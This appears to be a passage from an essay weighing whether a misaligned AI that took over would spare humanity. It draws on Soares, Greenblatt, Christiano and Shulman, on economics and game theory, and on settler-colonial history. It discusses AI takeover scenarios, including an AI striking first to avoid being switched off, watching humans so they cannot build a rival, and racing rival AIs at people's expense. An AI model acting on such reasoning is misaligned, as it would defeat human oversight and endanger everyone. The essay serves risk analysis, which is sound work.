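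Whether a misaligned AI would keep humans alive seems to depend on whether its motives include something like a rule about how to treat those who already exist. People who avoid killing strangers usually don't weigh the strangers' lives against other uses for the matter in their bodies. Developers try to train AI systems to follow rules of this sort, and GPT-4o followed one when it refused to give people tumours in order to cure cancer sooner. Commenters on Greenblatt's post doubt that such a rule would survive as the AI became much more powerful and thought harder about what it wanted, but nobody has been able to test this.

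### Where concern for humans might come from

The simplest possibility is that an AI picks up some concern for people from human writing, where the idea that one should not harm others without good reason is common. A commenter on Soares's post suggests that an AI trained on human culture would probably respect the boundaries of beings like us. Such an AI would have no goal of creating humans, but it would leave existing ones alone.

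Partial success at alignment could have a similar effect. Companies train their AI systems to be helpful and avoid harm. If this training partly failed, an AI might still end up with a distorted version of what its makers wanted, which might include some regard for human life. An AI could be misaligned enough to take power and still prefer to keep people alive if doing so took very few resources.

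Soares thinks this is much less likely than it sounds, because making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In his view, the hard part is getting the AI to value the right thing at all, and strengthening that concern should then be comparatively easy. Greenblatt answers that humans came to put some weight on what other beings want, although this too is a small target among all the things a mind could value. His critics object that he is generalising from one example.

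They are right that it is only one example, but nobody has a better one, and it is a reason not to be nearly certain that an AI would have no concern for us at all. Christiano says he knows of no plausible account of how an AI's mind works that would justify such certainty. He can imagine the chance of an AI caring a little being as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10. Today's language models also have more in common with the human material they were trained on than an arbitrary mind would. This makes some concern for us more likely, but it doesn't show that the concern would last.

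An AI that did not care about humans might still keep them alive to trade to someone who did. If it later met an alien civilisation that wanted humans preserved, it could exchange them for something it valued more. Soares accepts that an AI might store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but he thinks this is not what most people have in mind when they hope an AI will leave them alone.

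Some researchers also take seriously the idea of acausal trade, in which parties that can't communicate each predict what the other would do and keep their side of a bargain. In Christiano's example, people who had kept control of their own AI might be willing to give up much more than a billionth of a universe to improve their chances of survival. They could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. A real AI that had taken over couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it would have a reason to spare humans.

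Greenblatt gives such payments about 60% of the weight and any concern the AI might have of its own about 40%, though he is unsure. The payments seem the weakest part of the argument, because they require the AI to take these bargains seriously and somebody far away to want humans kept alive in a form that humans would accept. One commenter points out that some buyers might prefer a frozen copy or a zoo, and Greenblatt admits that others might spend their resources on something else.

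### Concern that does harm

A very small motive could also be enough for an AI to harm people, if one that small is enough for it to save them. A commenter on Greenblatt's post lists other things an AI might slightly want to do with the Earth, such as making it beautiful, saving its ecosystems, or creating plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. Some of these would go better without people, and others would need people of a kind that does not exist now.

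Soares similarly suspects that humans who decided to preserve nature would, given enough power, change it a great deal, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. An AI that cared about something roughly like humanity might likewise produce an improved imitation of it, which he doesn't count as letting us live. For example, an AI that had learned to value satisfied users might replace its existing users with ones who were easier to satisfy.

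Settler societies also harmed people they meant to help. In the late nineteenth-century United States, many of the reformers who supported boarding schools for Native children called themselves "Friends of the Indian". They also supported breaking up reservations into private farms, which they believed would help Native families prosper. Speculators and would-be settlers wanted the land too, and the reformers' support made taking it respectable. Congress adopted the policy in 1887 and ended it in 1934. In that time, Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million.

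A strong motive to kill people for its own sake seems less likely. Greenblatt thinks it could arise because humans are so prominent in an AI's training, but he expects most AIs to settle on broader goals once they reflect. He gives an 8 per cent chance that motives directed at humans would cause many deaths, and a 4 per cent chance that they would cause extinction.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then alive would die, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. He builds this guess from three causes of death: industrial expansion, motives directed at humans, and the takeover itself.

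For industrial expansion, he starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would fail, because of impatience, a race between AIs, or plain error. He cuts this to 15 per cent because the motive might turn out to be a large one. That leaves:

$$0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 0.72$$

So the motive exists and is strong enough about 72 per cent of the time. After a further small adjustment for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25 per cent chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

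If industry has not already caused extinction, he guesses that fighting during the takeover, or a deliberate attempt to get rid of opponents, would kill a quarter of people on average and have a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The three chances of extinction combine to about 23 per cent, close to his rounded 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds another quarter of humanity to the expected deaths and brings the total to about half.

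The result depends nearly entirely on the 85 per cent chance of a small motive. If that chance were 50 per cent, the chance that industry killed a large share of humanity would rise from about a quarter to well over half. If it were 5 per cent, which would be closer to Soares's view, the result would be about 96 per cent. The 85 per cent is a judgement without an experiment or historical record behind it, and Greenblatt describes the whole exercise as fairly low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

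He has since become less optimistic. In the comments he gives about a 35 per cent chance that an AI would care enough on its own to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on human survival. He gives a 75 per cent chance that payment would be a sufficient incentive, provided that the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, at least one motive would be present 84 per cent of the time, almost exactly his original figure. But he accepts that they are linked, since there would also be fewer buyers if minds rarely develop concern for others. The combined chance should therefore be lower. He now thinks there is about a 35 per cent chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity.

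In a comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later reduced it to about 20. Christiano thinks an AI takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of causing billions of deaths, and considers 99 per cent much too high. These figures are judgements that informed people disagree about and revise, rather than measured risks like a death rate.

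### What restraint cost the settlers

Settlers would have had to give up much more than a billionth of their wealth to spare native peoples. Land was most of what the settlers had or hoped to have. A grazier in Victoria who left the murnong fields to the people who ate from them would have lost his best grass, and often his whole business.

Many people at the time thought settlers should show restraint anyway. In 1835 the House of Commons set up a select committee on the treatment of native peoples in British settlements, chaired by Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had just led the parliamentary campaign to abolish slavery. The committee reported in 1837 that colonisation had been a disaster for native peoples, and that they had a plain right to their own soil. It wanted the government in London to take responsibility for protecting them, because it didn't trust settlers' own assemblies to do so.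 That year Buxton and the Quaker doctor Thomas Hodgkin helped found the Aborigines' Protection Society, which lobbied on these questions for more than seventy years.

Humanitarian objections did change some things. In 1838 stockmen murdered at least 28 Aboriginal people at Myall Creek in New South Wales, and the colonial government hanged seven of the killers, which infuriated many settlers. In New Zealand, humanitarian opinion in London helped persuade Britain to recognise Māori ownership of land in the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840. Britain also appointed a chief protector and four assistants for the Aboriginal people of the Port Phillip district, now Victoria.

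None of this stopped settlers from taking the land. The protectors could hand out food and report crimes, but they had no power to keep sheep off the grass. When the government abolished their posts at the end of 1849, the district had several million sheep. Its Aboriginal population had fallen from perhaps 10,000 to about 2,000 in under twenty years, through disease, hunger and violence. After Myall Creek, settlers who killed Aboriginal people took more care to hide it. Māori kept their land longer, partly because they were numerous and well armed, but they had lost most of it by the end of the century.

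In the United States, churches and women's groups petitioned against the removal of the Cherokee and their neighbours. The House of Representatives passed the Removal Act of 1830 by only 102 votes to 97. Much of the opposition came from the northern states, whose people would get none of the land, while southern members voted heavily in favour.

The people who cared most were therefore seldom the ones who would have to give something up. Buxton owned no sheep in Australia, so he lost nothing by being generous with its grazing land, and the men who did own sheep there easily ignored him. If a single AI in full control had any concern for humans, it would also be the one choosing where to build, and it would have to give up far less than the settlers would have. If it had no concern for humans, they would lack even an ineffective advocate like Buxton.

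Settler colonies did not always leave Aboriginal people their land either, even when they could easily have spared it. Coranderrk, an Aboriginal farming settlement near Melbourne, had 4,850 acres at its largest, less than a ten-thousandth of Victoria. The residents cleared it and grew prize-winning hops. Leaving it alone would have made little difference to the colony as a whole, but neighbouring farmers wanted that particular land and pressed the government to close the settlement. In 1893 the government took about half of it.

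Humanitarians did better when they asked for something that took almost nothing from settlers. In 1848 Earl Grey, the minister for the colonies, instructed that grazing leases should not take away Aboriginal people's right to hunt and gather on unfenced land. Graziers mostly ignored this, and it did Aboriginal people little good for well over a century. Then in 1996 the High Court of Australia ruled, in a case brought by the Wik people of Queensland, that grazing leases had not necessarily ended native rights to the land.

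## Whether humans would be useful or dangerous to an AI

An AI with no concern for humans might still have selfish reasons to leave them alone. It might gain more from their work than from their land, or removing them might use more resources than the land would provide. People who expect an AI to trade with humans often rely on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's 1817 result that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

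### What comparative advantage leaves out

Suppose an AI can make 100 machine parts or do 50 repairs in an hour, while a human can make one part or do two repairs. The AI is far better at both, but in the time it takes to do one repair, the AI could have made two parts and the human only half a part.

If they trade at one part per repair, the human spends the hour on two repairs and receives two parts, twice as many as they could have made alone. The AI could have done both repairs itself in under two and a half minutes, but it can make four parts in that time, so it gains by giving the human two parts to do the repairs instead.

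This calculation compares trade with no trade. In Ricardo's example, England sells cloth to Portugal and buys wine, and neither country considers seizing the other's land. An AI that had taken over could seize whatever it liked. Suppose the land and energy that sustain the human for an hour would let the AI make another ten parts.

| What the AI does | Gain per hour, in parts |
|---|---|
| Leaves the human alone | 0 |
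| Trades at one part per repair | 2 |
| Makes the human do repairs for nothing | 4 |
| Takes the human's land and energy | 10, minus the cost of taking them |

Even as a slave, the human would be worth less to the AI than the resources that kept them alive. In a country with working courts, the human could rent the land to the AI for nine parts an hour and live well on the rent. But if the AI could take the land for less than nine parts' worth of effort, it would have no reason to pay.

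Let g be what the AI gains by dealing with the human, r what it could make with the human's resources, and f the cost of taking them, including the risk of a fight. An AI that cares only about output leaves the human in place if:

$$g + f > r$$

Being useful raises g, and being dangerous usually raises f. Yudkowsky makes the same criticism of Ricardo's arithmetic, saying it assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist.

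Feeding people would take a lot of land or power that an AI could use for other things. The world has about 0.6 hectares of farmland per person, and solar panels covering that area could supply 240 kilowatts. Growing food under lamps would need much less space, but would still take about 10 kilowatts per person. If a robot could do the same work as a person on two kilowatts, including its computer, the AI could run five robots on the power needed to feed one person.

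The robots would also have to be built, while eight billion people already exist. People would therefore be most useful to an AI when it was short of robots, as it probably would be at first.

### What happened to horses

The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million at the end of the First World War to about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull as well as before, but a tractor did the work of several and, unlike a horse, needed no fuel on days it wasn't used. Growing feed for the animals had taken up about a quarter of the country's cropland, and farmers who bought tractors could grow crops to sell on that land instead.

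Horses kept a comparative advantage in some jobs even as their numbers fell, but few of those jobs earned enough to cover the cost of their feed. Much of the decline came from farmers not breeding replacements, though owners also sold large numbers for slaughter. The United States now has between six and seven million horses, mostly because people enjoy riding them.

Unlike horses, humans can buy their own land, learn a different job and say what they would accept in return for their work. The case for trade between humans and an AI depends on these abilities.

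### The case for trade

In *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace disputes the claim that an AI would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. She points out that ants could do a lot for us, such as cleaning inside pipes, mending things in tiny spaces and leaving our kitchens when asked. We don't hire them because we can't explain the job or make an agreement they would keep. An AI could talk to humans, who do make agreements and often keep them.

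Grace is right that a huge difference in ability doesn't have to prevent trade, but the weaker side might still get poor terms. Someone who could talk to ants might pay them to leave the kitchen, but wouldn't pay more than ant poison costs.

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that humans and a misaligned AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. An AI without legal rights has little to lose, because people can switch it off or alter its goals at any time. To make trade safer for both sides, Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. An AI could then build up wealth through many small trades, and attacking humans would put its future income at risk.

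The prospect of repeated trade is a good reason for peace between parties who can hurt each other. It does much less to restrain an AI that is certain to win, because stolen land also produces something every year. In the example, for as long as the human is there, the AI would gain ten parts an hour by taking the land, compared with two extra parts an hour from trade. The proposal also needs courts that the AI can't overrule, so it might help to prevent a takeover but would do little for people after one.

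Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, has argued that AIs with goals unlike ours would usually do better by compromising and trading than by fighting. He is much less hopeful about wages. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he explains that comparative advantage ensures people will have something to sell, but not that they will earn enough to live on. If the number of AI workers grows much faster than the supply of land, energy and machinery, each extra worker adds less to output, and wages fall.

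People might then live on rent, dividends or government support, which horses never had. But all of these depend on somebody enforcing people's claims to the money, and after a takeover the AI would decide how much, if anything, to pay.

Those who doubt that trade would protect us add that an AI would trade with humans only while they were worth more to it than their replacements. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to get $77 from the billionaire Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Even if Arnault would get $77 worth of use from the biscuit, he won't pay that much if a shop sells the same one for less.

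A human worker would likewise have to cost less than a robot. Suppose an AI's machines would need 20 kilowatts to do a person's job, so the person's work is worth 20 kilowatts to the AI. If the machines' efficiency doubles every two years, the work would be worth only 10 kilowatts after two years, just enough to grow the person's food under lamps. After less than nine years it would be worth one kilowatt, and the person would still need as much food as before.

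Similarly, fur traders had depended on native trappers for two centuries, but by the 1840s beaver were scarce in much of North America and fashionable hats were made of silk.

### When settlers bought land and when they seized it

Settlers often paid for land in North America. Central Michigan University's *A Brief History of Land Transfers* reports that British settlers found it simpler and cheaper to buy land than to take it, because taking it almost always led to war.

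The economists Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, turned this observation into a model. In it, settlers and Native Americans choose between fighting and negotiating, and fight more often when fighting gets easier or negotiating gets harder. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, the model explains why relations grew more violent as settlement moved west. Farming peoples in the East had clear land rights that their neighbours recognised, so buyers knew whom to pay. People on the Plains followed the bison and found it harder to enforce a claim to any particular place.

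The army also grew. Settlers who wanted land once had to fight for it themselves or call out the local militia, which gave them a reason to negotiate. A professional army let them pass the cost of fighting to taxpayers and gave officers a career interest in war.

The main evidence is a count of treaties and battles. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes a summary by the journalist John Tierney, who says treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles became much more frequent while treaties stopped. According to the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, the United States had paid some $800 million for native land by the twentieth century, or about 42 cents for every acre in the 48 contiguous states.

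The pattern fits the model, but many things besides the army changed between 1790 and 1870. Summaries of the paper also differ on when the standing army appeared. Tierney dates it to the war with Mexico in the 1840s, and The American Conservative dates it to the years after the Civil War. The United States had kept a small regular army since its early years, so the change was in the army's size.

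Counting each treaty as a peaceful trade is a bigger problem. Treaties were most common in a period that includes the 1830s, when the United States expelled the Cherokee under a treaty most of them rejected. In *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, Carlos, Feir and Redish describe land deals as a spectrum from free exchange to outright theft. They find that treaty terms got worse for native nations as the United States became more powerful.

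Settlers' military strength lowers the price they pay for land, even without a war. Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to the settlers and 40 to the tribe living there, and a war would cost the tribe 10. Each side compares a sale with what it would expect to get from a war.

| | Evenly matched | Settlers much stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Settlers' chance of winning | 50% | 90% |
| Cost of war to the settlers | 20 | 5 |
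| Most the settlers would pay | 70 | 15 |
| Least the tribe would accept | 10 | 0 |

In the left-hand column, the settlers expect to gain 30 from a war, so they would pay up to 70 for the land. In the right-hand column, they expect to gain 85, so they would pay at most 15. The tribe would take almost anything, because it expects to lose the war and the land. The records would show a peaceful sale in both cases.

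*The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) tested a theory of this kind on treaties with the United States, and concluded that the government used its military strength to reduce what it paid for land. Settlers could also make threats more convincing by doing some damage first. *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) criticises treating the decision as a choice between raiding and trading, because that leaves this tactic out. In the paper's model, the settlers choose how much violence to use, the native people decide how strongly to resist, and then the settlers make an offer. The settlers use violence to lower the price, which can include driving off game or spreading disease as well as attacks. The model is an argument about incentives rather than a test of them, but it describes the Cherokee's experience better than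 a free market does.

Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo also find that war becomes more likely when the people living on the land value it more. If the tribe in the right-hand column valued its land at 400 instead of 40, it would refuse anything below 30, the settlers would offer no more than 15, and the two sides would fight. After prospectors found gold in the Black Hills, the United States offered the Lakota $6 million for them in 1875. The Lakota, who held the hills sacred, refused. The United States fought them the next year and took the hills in 1877.

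Humans would be in a similar position if an AI wanted the whole Earth. A tribe that sold its land could in principle live somewhere else, but few people would sell the only planet they can live on at any price. An AI that could win easily would also offer very little. It might buy land while war was still risky or expensive, as the United States did when it was weak, and stop paying once it was strong.

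### Māori and Aboriginal Australians

Britain recognised Māori ownership of land in 1840, but signed no treaty with any Aboriginal people in Australia. Claire Zabel (2026), in *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, compares the two cases to find lessons for people who might face a more powerful AI. Zabel, a grant-maker rather than a historian, thinks colonisation was disastrous for both groups but noticeably worse in Australia. She suggests Māori did better partly because they were harder to fight and more useful to trade with.

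The history supports her on both points. In 1840 about 2,000 Europeans lived in New Zealand, among some 80,000 Māori. Māori had been selling flax, potatoes and pork to visiting ships for decades, and had bought thousands of muskets, which they used in devastating wars against each other. In the 1850s they grew much of Auckland's food and shipped wheat to Australia.

When settlers' demands for land led to a major war in New Zealand in the 1860s, Britain needed more than 10,000 regular soldiers to fight it. At Gate Pā in 1864, about 230 Māori sheltered from a heavy bombardment in trenches and bunkers, then beat back an assault by a force of about 1,700. Belich argues in *The New Zealand Wars* that Māori had developed fortifications that largely cancelled out the British advantage in artillery.

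Aboriginal Australians belonged to hundreds of separate peoples, most of whom lived in small groups without a ruler who could sign an agreement for all of them. They had few guns, and graziers wanted little from them that they could not get elsewhere, apart from labour in some districts. They still fought back. The historian Henry Reynolds once estimated that frontier fighting killed between 2,000 and 2,500 settlers and at least 20,000 Aboriginal people, and more recent estimates of Aboriginal deaths are much higher. But their attacks were scattered over a continent and more than a century, and seldom delayed settlement for long.

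Zabel also notes that Britain colonised New Zealand about fifty years later, when humanitarian opinion was stronger. Victoria is a rough test of how much this mattered, since settlers arrived there in the 1830s too. In 1835 John Batman claimed to have bought about 600,000 acres around what is now Melbourne from Aboriginal elders, in exchange for blankets, knives, flour and other goods. The governor declared the deal void because the land belonged to the Crown. Five years later, Britain signed the Treaty of Waitangi in New Zealand. A change in moral opinion can't explain the difference on its own.

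Zabel draws on these cases to suggest that a weaker party should adopt the stronger side's technology quickly, coordinate well, learn how its opponents think and make itself worth keeping as a trading partner. It should also let the stronger side know what it would lose by attacking, preferably without violence that might provoke revenge.

This is sensible advice for people dealing with an AI that still has something to fear. But Māori could catch up because European and American traders competed to sell them muskets, and a musket worked as well for a Māori fighter as for a British soldier. An AI would have little reason to sell humans a system as capable as itself. Zabel admits that even centuries later, it is often unclear what the weaker side should have done.

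### Whether humans could build a rival

The greatest danger humans would pose to an AI that had taken over might be that they could build another one. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people who had made one superintelligence might make a competitor. Taking them apart for materials sounds much easier to him than setting up surveillance that would catch every attempt, even when people tried to evade it.

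Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, replies that surveillance would take few resources. Several superintelligent AI police could watch each person and also run the local housing and equipment. He says they would not need a large amount of resources compared with keeping the person alive, and would use far less than a trillionth of what the AI has.

His numbers hold for an AI that has already expanded a long way. If the police watching each person ran on one kilowatt, watching eight billion people would take 8 TW, about one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output. But that is 160 times as much power as all data centres used in 2024, so an AI that had only just taken over would not have enough power to do it.

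An AI in that position could save much of the effort of watching people by monitoring computers instead. Training a powerful AI currently takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones. If the AI controlled those companies' factories and the large data centres, a farmer in Kenya would pose little threat to it. Monitoring computers would become less reliable if people learned to build a powerful AI with far fewer chips, since a few hundred are easier to hide than a few hundred thousand.

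Shulman's reply removes one reason to kill people but doesn't give an AI a reason to keep them alive. An AI with no use or concern for humans would compare the resources needed to watch them forever with those needed to kill them once. Shulman thinks it could have other reasons to keep them alive, including trade, science and uncertainty about how other powerful beings would react. Because watching people would take so few resources, even a weak reason could be enough.

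### How frontier reprisals began

Settlers often feared for their animals but seldom feared that native people would build a rival power. In *Patterns of frontier genocide 1803–1910*, Madley (2004) finds the same sequence in Tasmania, northern California and German South West Africa. Settlers took the resources that people lived on, and the people attacked settlers and their property. When the settlers could not quickly defeat them, they turned to extermination.

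In Tasmania, the number of sheep grew from 54,600 in 1816 to 791,120 in 1828, and farms and pastures came to cover nearly 30 per cent of the island. Much of this land had been prime hunting ground. Aboriginal Tasmanians made more than 100 attacks in 1826 and 1827, killing 42 Europeans, and made twice as many attacks in 1828 as in 1827. The colony's soldiers had trained for European battles and could rarely find anyone to fight. The lieutenant governor complained that the attackers would appear, do some damage and vanish.

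George Arthur, the lieutenant-governor of Tasmania, declared martial law in November 1828, which made it legal to kill Aboriginal people in the settled districts. By one estimate, about 1,500 Aboriginal Tasmanians were alive in 1824. Fewer than 300 were left in 1835. Historians still disagree about whether to call British policy there genocide.

The Yuki of northern California lost their food in much the same way after settlers arrived in their valleys in 1854. The settlers' hogs, cattle and horses ate the plants that the Yuki gathered, and ranchers drove away people who came to dig roots. Hungry Yuki began killing livestock. After one farmer lost twenty hogs, his party shot three Yuki, and the local reservation hanged five more. In May 1859, settlers killed 240 Yuki in revenge for the loss of one stallion.

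Madley gives other causes for the attacks besides hunger. Settlers and sealers abducted and raped Aboriginal Tasmanian women, and Californians kidnapped Yuki children for their labour. An AI would have no obvious motive for either. But if its factories ruined farmland, people would have reason to break into its stores for food, cut its power lines or take revenge, even if they had no hope of winning.

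The Yuki case also counts against blaming the army for the move from trade to seizure. The United States Army refused to join the war against the Yuki. Settlers did the killing themselves, and in 1859 the governor of California commissioned a force of volunteers under Walter Jarboe, who reported killing 283 warriors in about four months. The state legislature later set aside $9,347 for the expedition's debts. Anderson and McChesney's more general point still holds, since the settlers were again able to have others pay for the fighting.

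The Yuki killed few settlers, but this did not protect them. Māori forces could inflict heavy losses on British attackers, so Britain had some reason to negotiate. The Yuki could do enough damage to anger the settlers but not enough to stop them. In 1856 the San Francisco Bulletin called extermination the "quickest and cheapest remedy" for Indian attacks. The Bulletin compared costs much as Soares does, but California's settlers had no cheap way to guard every hog.

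### A weak AI and a secure one

An AI might have more reason to attack humans while they could still defeat it, because they could switch it off or build a rival. But it would also depend on people at that stage to run power stations, make chips and repair machines, so killing everyone would cut off its own supplies. It might instead try to take control early and leave most of the workforce alive, much as colonial governments did when they needed native labour.

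Humans would have the most bargaining power at this stage, and a deal could benefit both sides, but neither could easily trust the other to keep it. If both expected the AI to become stronger, humans would know that it could break its promises later, and so would have a reason to act against it now. The AI could predict this and strike first. The legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AIs might reduce the danger by giving the AI a peaceful way to get some of what it wants, but they couldn't guarantee how it would behave once it no longer needed the courts.

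A secure AI would have much less to fear from humans. It could use machines to guard its power lines around the clock and catch saboteurs without burning down their villages, so it would lack the settlers' main excuse for massacres. But humans could no longer force it to bargain. In the earlier formula, f would be close to zero, and g would fall as robots replaced human workers. The AI would then take the land unless it valued the people on it for some other reason.

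## What changes if several AIs compete for resources

An AI that ruled alone could spare people just by deciding to. No one had that kind of control over settlers. Thousands of families, land companies and colonial governments wanted land at the same time, and anyone who tried to stop them had to restrain them all.

### The Royal Proclamation of 1763

Britain tried to do this after the Seven Years' War, when it took over France's claims to the country between the Appalachian Mountains and the Mississippi. The *Royal Proclamation of 1763*, issued by George III on 7 October, in effect forbade the governors of the older colonies to grant land west of the Appalachians. It set that country aside as Indian hunting grounds, barred British subjects from buying or settling it without a licence, and ordered those already there to leave. Even where it allowed settlement, only the Crown could buy land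 from Native peoples, and only at a public meeting of the sellers, because private buyers had committed "great Frauds and Abuses."

The king imposed the ban only "for the present," and his reasons had a lot to do with money. Colonists who seized land kept starting wars, and Virginia Places' *The Proclamation Line of 1763* explains that taxpayers in England were helping to pay for the colonies' defence. In the summer of 1763, Native nations around the Great Lakes had captured several British forts. Mount Vernon's *Proclamation Line of 1763* says Britain also feared that western farmers would smuggle surplus crops to foreign markets, and preferred settlers to stay within reach of its own trade and officials.

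Two superintendents of Indian affairs had to enforce a boundary that ran the length of the colonies, and squatters ignored it. Daniel Boone was hunting and exploring in Kentucky by 1769, and in 1774 James Harrod led 31 men there to found a town.

The ban hindered speculators more, because they needed legal title to sell land, and the king refused the land companies' requests for grants. But the speculators expected him to give way. In a letter printed by Encyclopedia Virginia, George Washington told a surveyor in confidence that he saw the ban only as a temporary way "to quiet the Minds of the Indians." He wanted the surveyor's help securing some of the best land in the meantime.

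Our American Revolution's *The Proclamation Line* points out that colonies such as Virginia and Pennsylvania kept their claims to the west. Prominent colonists lobbied to move the line, and British officials moved it through two treaties in 1768. In one, the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, gave up Kentucky, where the Shawnee and others hunted. Parliament tried again to control the west in 1774 by adding much of it to Quebec. NC Anchor concludes that Britain's frontier policy united frontiersmen, Virginia speculators and New Englanders against it. In 1783, Britain handed the whole region to the United States.

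In his 1783 *Letter to James Duane*, Washington proposed that the new national government police a boundary and buy land fairly instead of taking it by force. He still owned land in the west, but he was now thinking about a government that would have to pay for its own wars.

The colonists who defied the king and settled west of the mountains weren't necessarily greedier than those who obeyed. A Virginian who stayed east did not save Kentucky for the Shawnee, because someone else would take the plot he had given up. Settlers kept the land they took, while everyone shared the burden of the wars that followed.

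### Why rival AIs might kill people whom one AI would spare

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, more likely than Soares's case of a completely indifferent AI. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that AIs at war might have to grow as fast as possible, or seize what humans hold, to win. Growing a few days faster would barely increase the total resources the AIs eventually get, but it could give one of them a much larger share.

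Settlers in Oklahoma raced for land in this way on 22 April 1889. Some 50,000 people waited at the edge of nearly two million acres for a signal at noon, and by evening they had claimed most of the plots. If they had all agreed to start a week later, they would have taken the same land. But anyone who started a few hours after the others would have found little left, and many of the best plots went to people who had sneaked in early.

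Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, gives two conditions under which a race between AIs would override a slight wish to keep humans alive. The AIs must be unable to coordinate, and any AI that tried to spare humans must lose a substantial fraction of its resources by doing so. The second condition could be met even though he estimates that sparing humans would take less than a billionth of the AIs' combined resources, because a single AI could lose a far larger share of its own by falling behind the others.

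### What a month's delay does in a race

A month's delay would lose a sole ruler about one part in 60 billion of the galaxies it could reach. Now suppose two AIs are the same size, and one pauses for a time d while its rival goes on doubling every T:

$$\frac{\text{size of the AI that waits}}{\text{size of its rival}} = 2^{-d/T}$$

An AI that waits a month ends up about 6 per cent smaller than its rival if industry doubles every year, and half its rival's size if industry doubles every month. It won't catch up as long as both grow at the same rate.

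The next table shows the choice each AI faces if industry doubles every year. It assumes that the AIs eventually divide everything in proportion to their size, and that people survive only if both wait, because either AI's industry could ruin the Earth. The numbers are percentages of all resources, and h is how much each AI values human survival, on the same scale.

| | B waits a month | B keeps building |
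|---|---|---|
| A waits a month | A gets 50 + h, B gets 50 + h | A gets 48.6, B gets 51.4 |
| A keeps building | A gets 51.4, B gets 48.6 | A gets 50, B gets 50 |

If both AIs are waiting, either could gain 1.4 points by stopping, but it would lose h. Sparing humans is therefore stable only if h is at least 1.4, nearly a billion times the h a sole ruler would need to spare them.

For any smaller h above zero, the AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both keep building even though both would be better off if they both waited. Greenblatt gives perhaps a 30 per cent chance that an AI would be willing to use more than a thousandth of its resources to keep humans alive, which he calls a large motive. A thousandth of everything is 0.1 on this scale, so even an AI with a motive several times that size would keep building.

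An h above 1.4 doesn't guarantee that people survive. If A expects B to build, A does better by building too, since waiting would leave A smaller without saving anyone. Two AIs that both cared a good deal about humans could still kill them because neither trusted the other to stop.

Faster growth makes waiting much harder to sustain:

| Growth | Size of the AI that waits, compared with its rival | Its share of everything | Smallest h that keeps both waiting |
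|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 94% | 48.6% | 1.4 |
| Doubles every month | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| Doubles every 16 days | 27% | 21% | 29 |
| Any rate, if the larger AI takes everything | Smaller | 0 | 50 |

The 16-day row uses Binder's limit for plastic solar panels, which a whole economy would probably not reach. The last row matters more for Christiano's argument. With yearly doubling, a lead of two days would make an AI only 0.4 per cent larger. A few days would matter as much as he suggests only if growth were extremely fast, or if a tiny lead decided who got what, as it did in Oklahoma. A 0.4 per cent advantage in size doesn't usually decide wars between human states, though nobody knows whether the same would be true of wars between AIs.

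An AI whose value levels off as its resources grow has much less to gain from racing. For the slowly levelling AI described earlier, whose value is x / (x + 0.001), raising its share from 50 to 51.4 per cent would add less than a hundredth of 1 per cent to its value. It would be willing to wait rather than race if its rival were like itself. But if its rival wanted everything and a small lead could win a war, it would have to keep up or risk losing nearly all it valued.

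The tables also assume that one AI can't protect people alone. If A could shelter everyone during its month of waiting, whatever B did, it would do so for any h above 1.4. But B would get the same benefit without falling behind, so each AI would prefer the other to build the shelters. People would then survive only if one of them gave in and built the shelters before the Earth became unlivable.

### Whether the AIs could agree to wait

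The race would be much less dangerous if each AI could see what the other was doing. Suppose B notices within a day that A has started building again, and B starts again too. With yearly doubling, A's head start is then worth only about 0.05 points instead of 1.4, so an h of 0.05 would be enough to keep both waiting. If they had also agreed that whichever one cheated must hand over 2 per cent of everything, and could enforce this, neither would gain by cheating even if h were zero.

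AIs may be better able to make such agreements than colonists were. Two AIs might let each other inspect their code, or jointly build a third system to hold the weapons and enforce the deal, neither of which the king could do with a squatter. There might also be only a few AIs to bring into the agreement, whereas the king had to deal with thousands of settlers who could each cross the mountains unseen. But such an agreement depends on each AI being able to check that the other is running the code it showed, which people can't reliably do for today's systems.

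Each party would also give up very little by setting the Earth aside, provided that all of them did. Twelve governments agreed to something similar for Antarctica in 1959, when they signed a treaty that froze territorial claims. A later agreement banned mining. It helped that nobody had found anything there worth mining. The Earth would be a harder case at first, because all the factories would be on it, and an AI that already had machines on Mercury would give up less than one that didn't.

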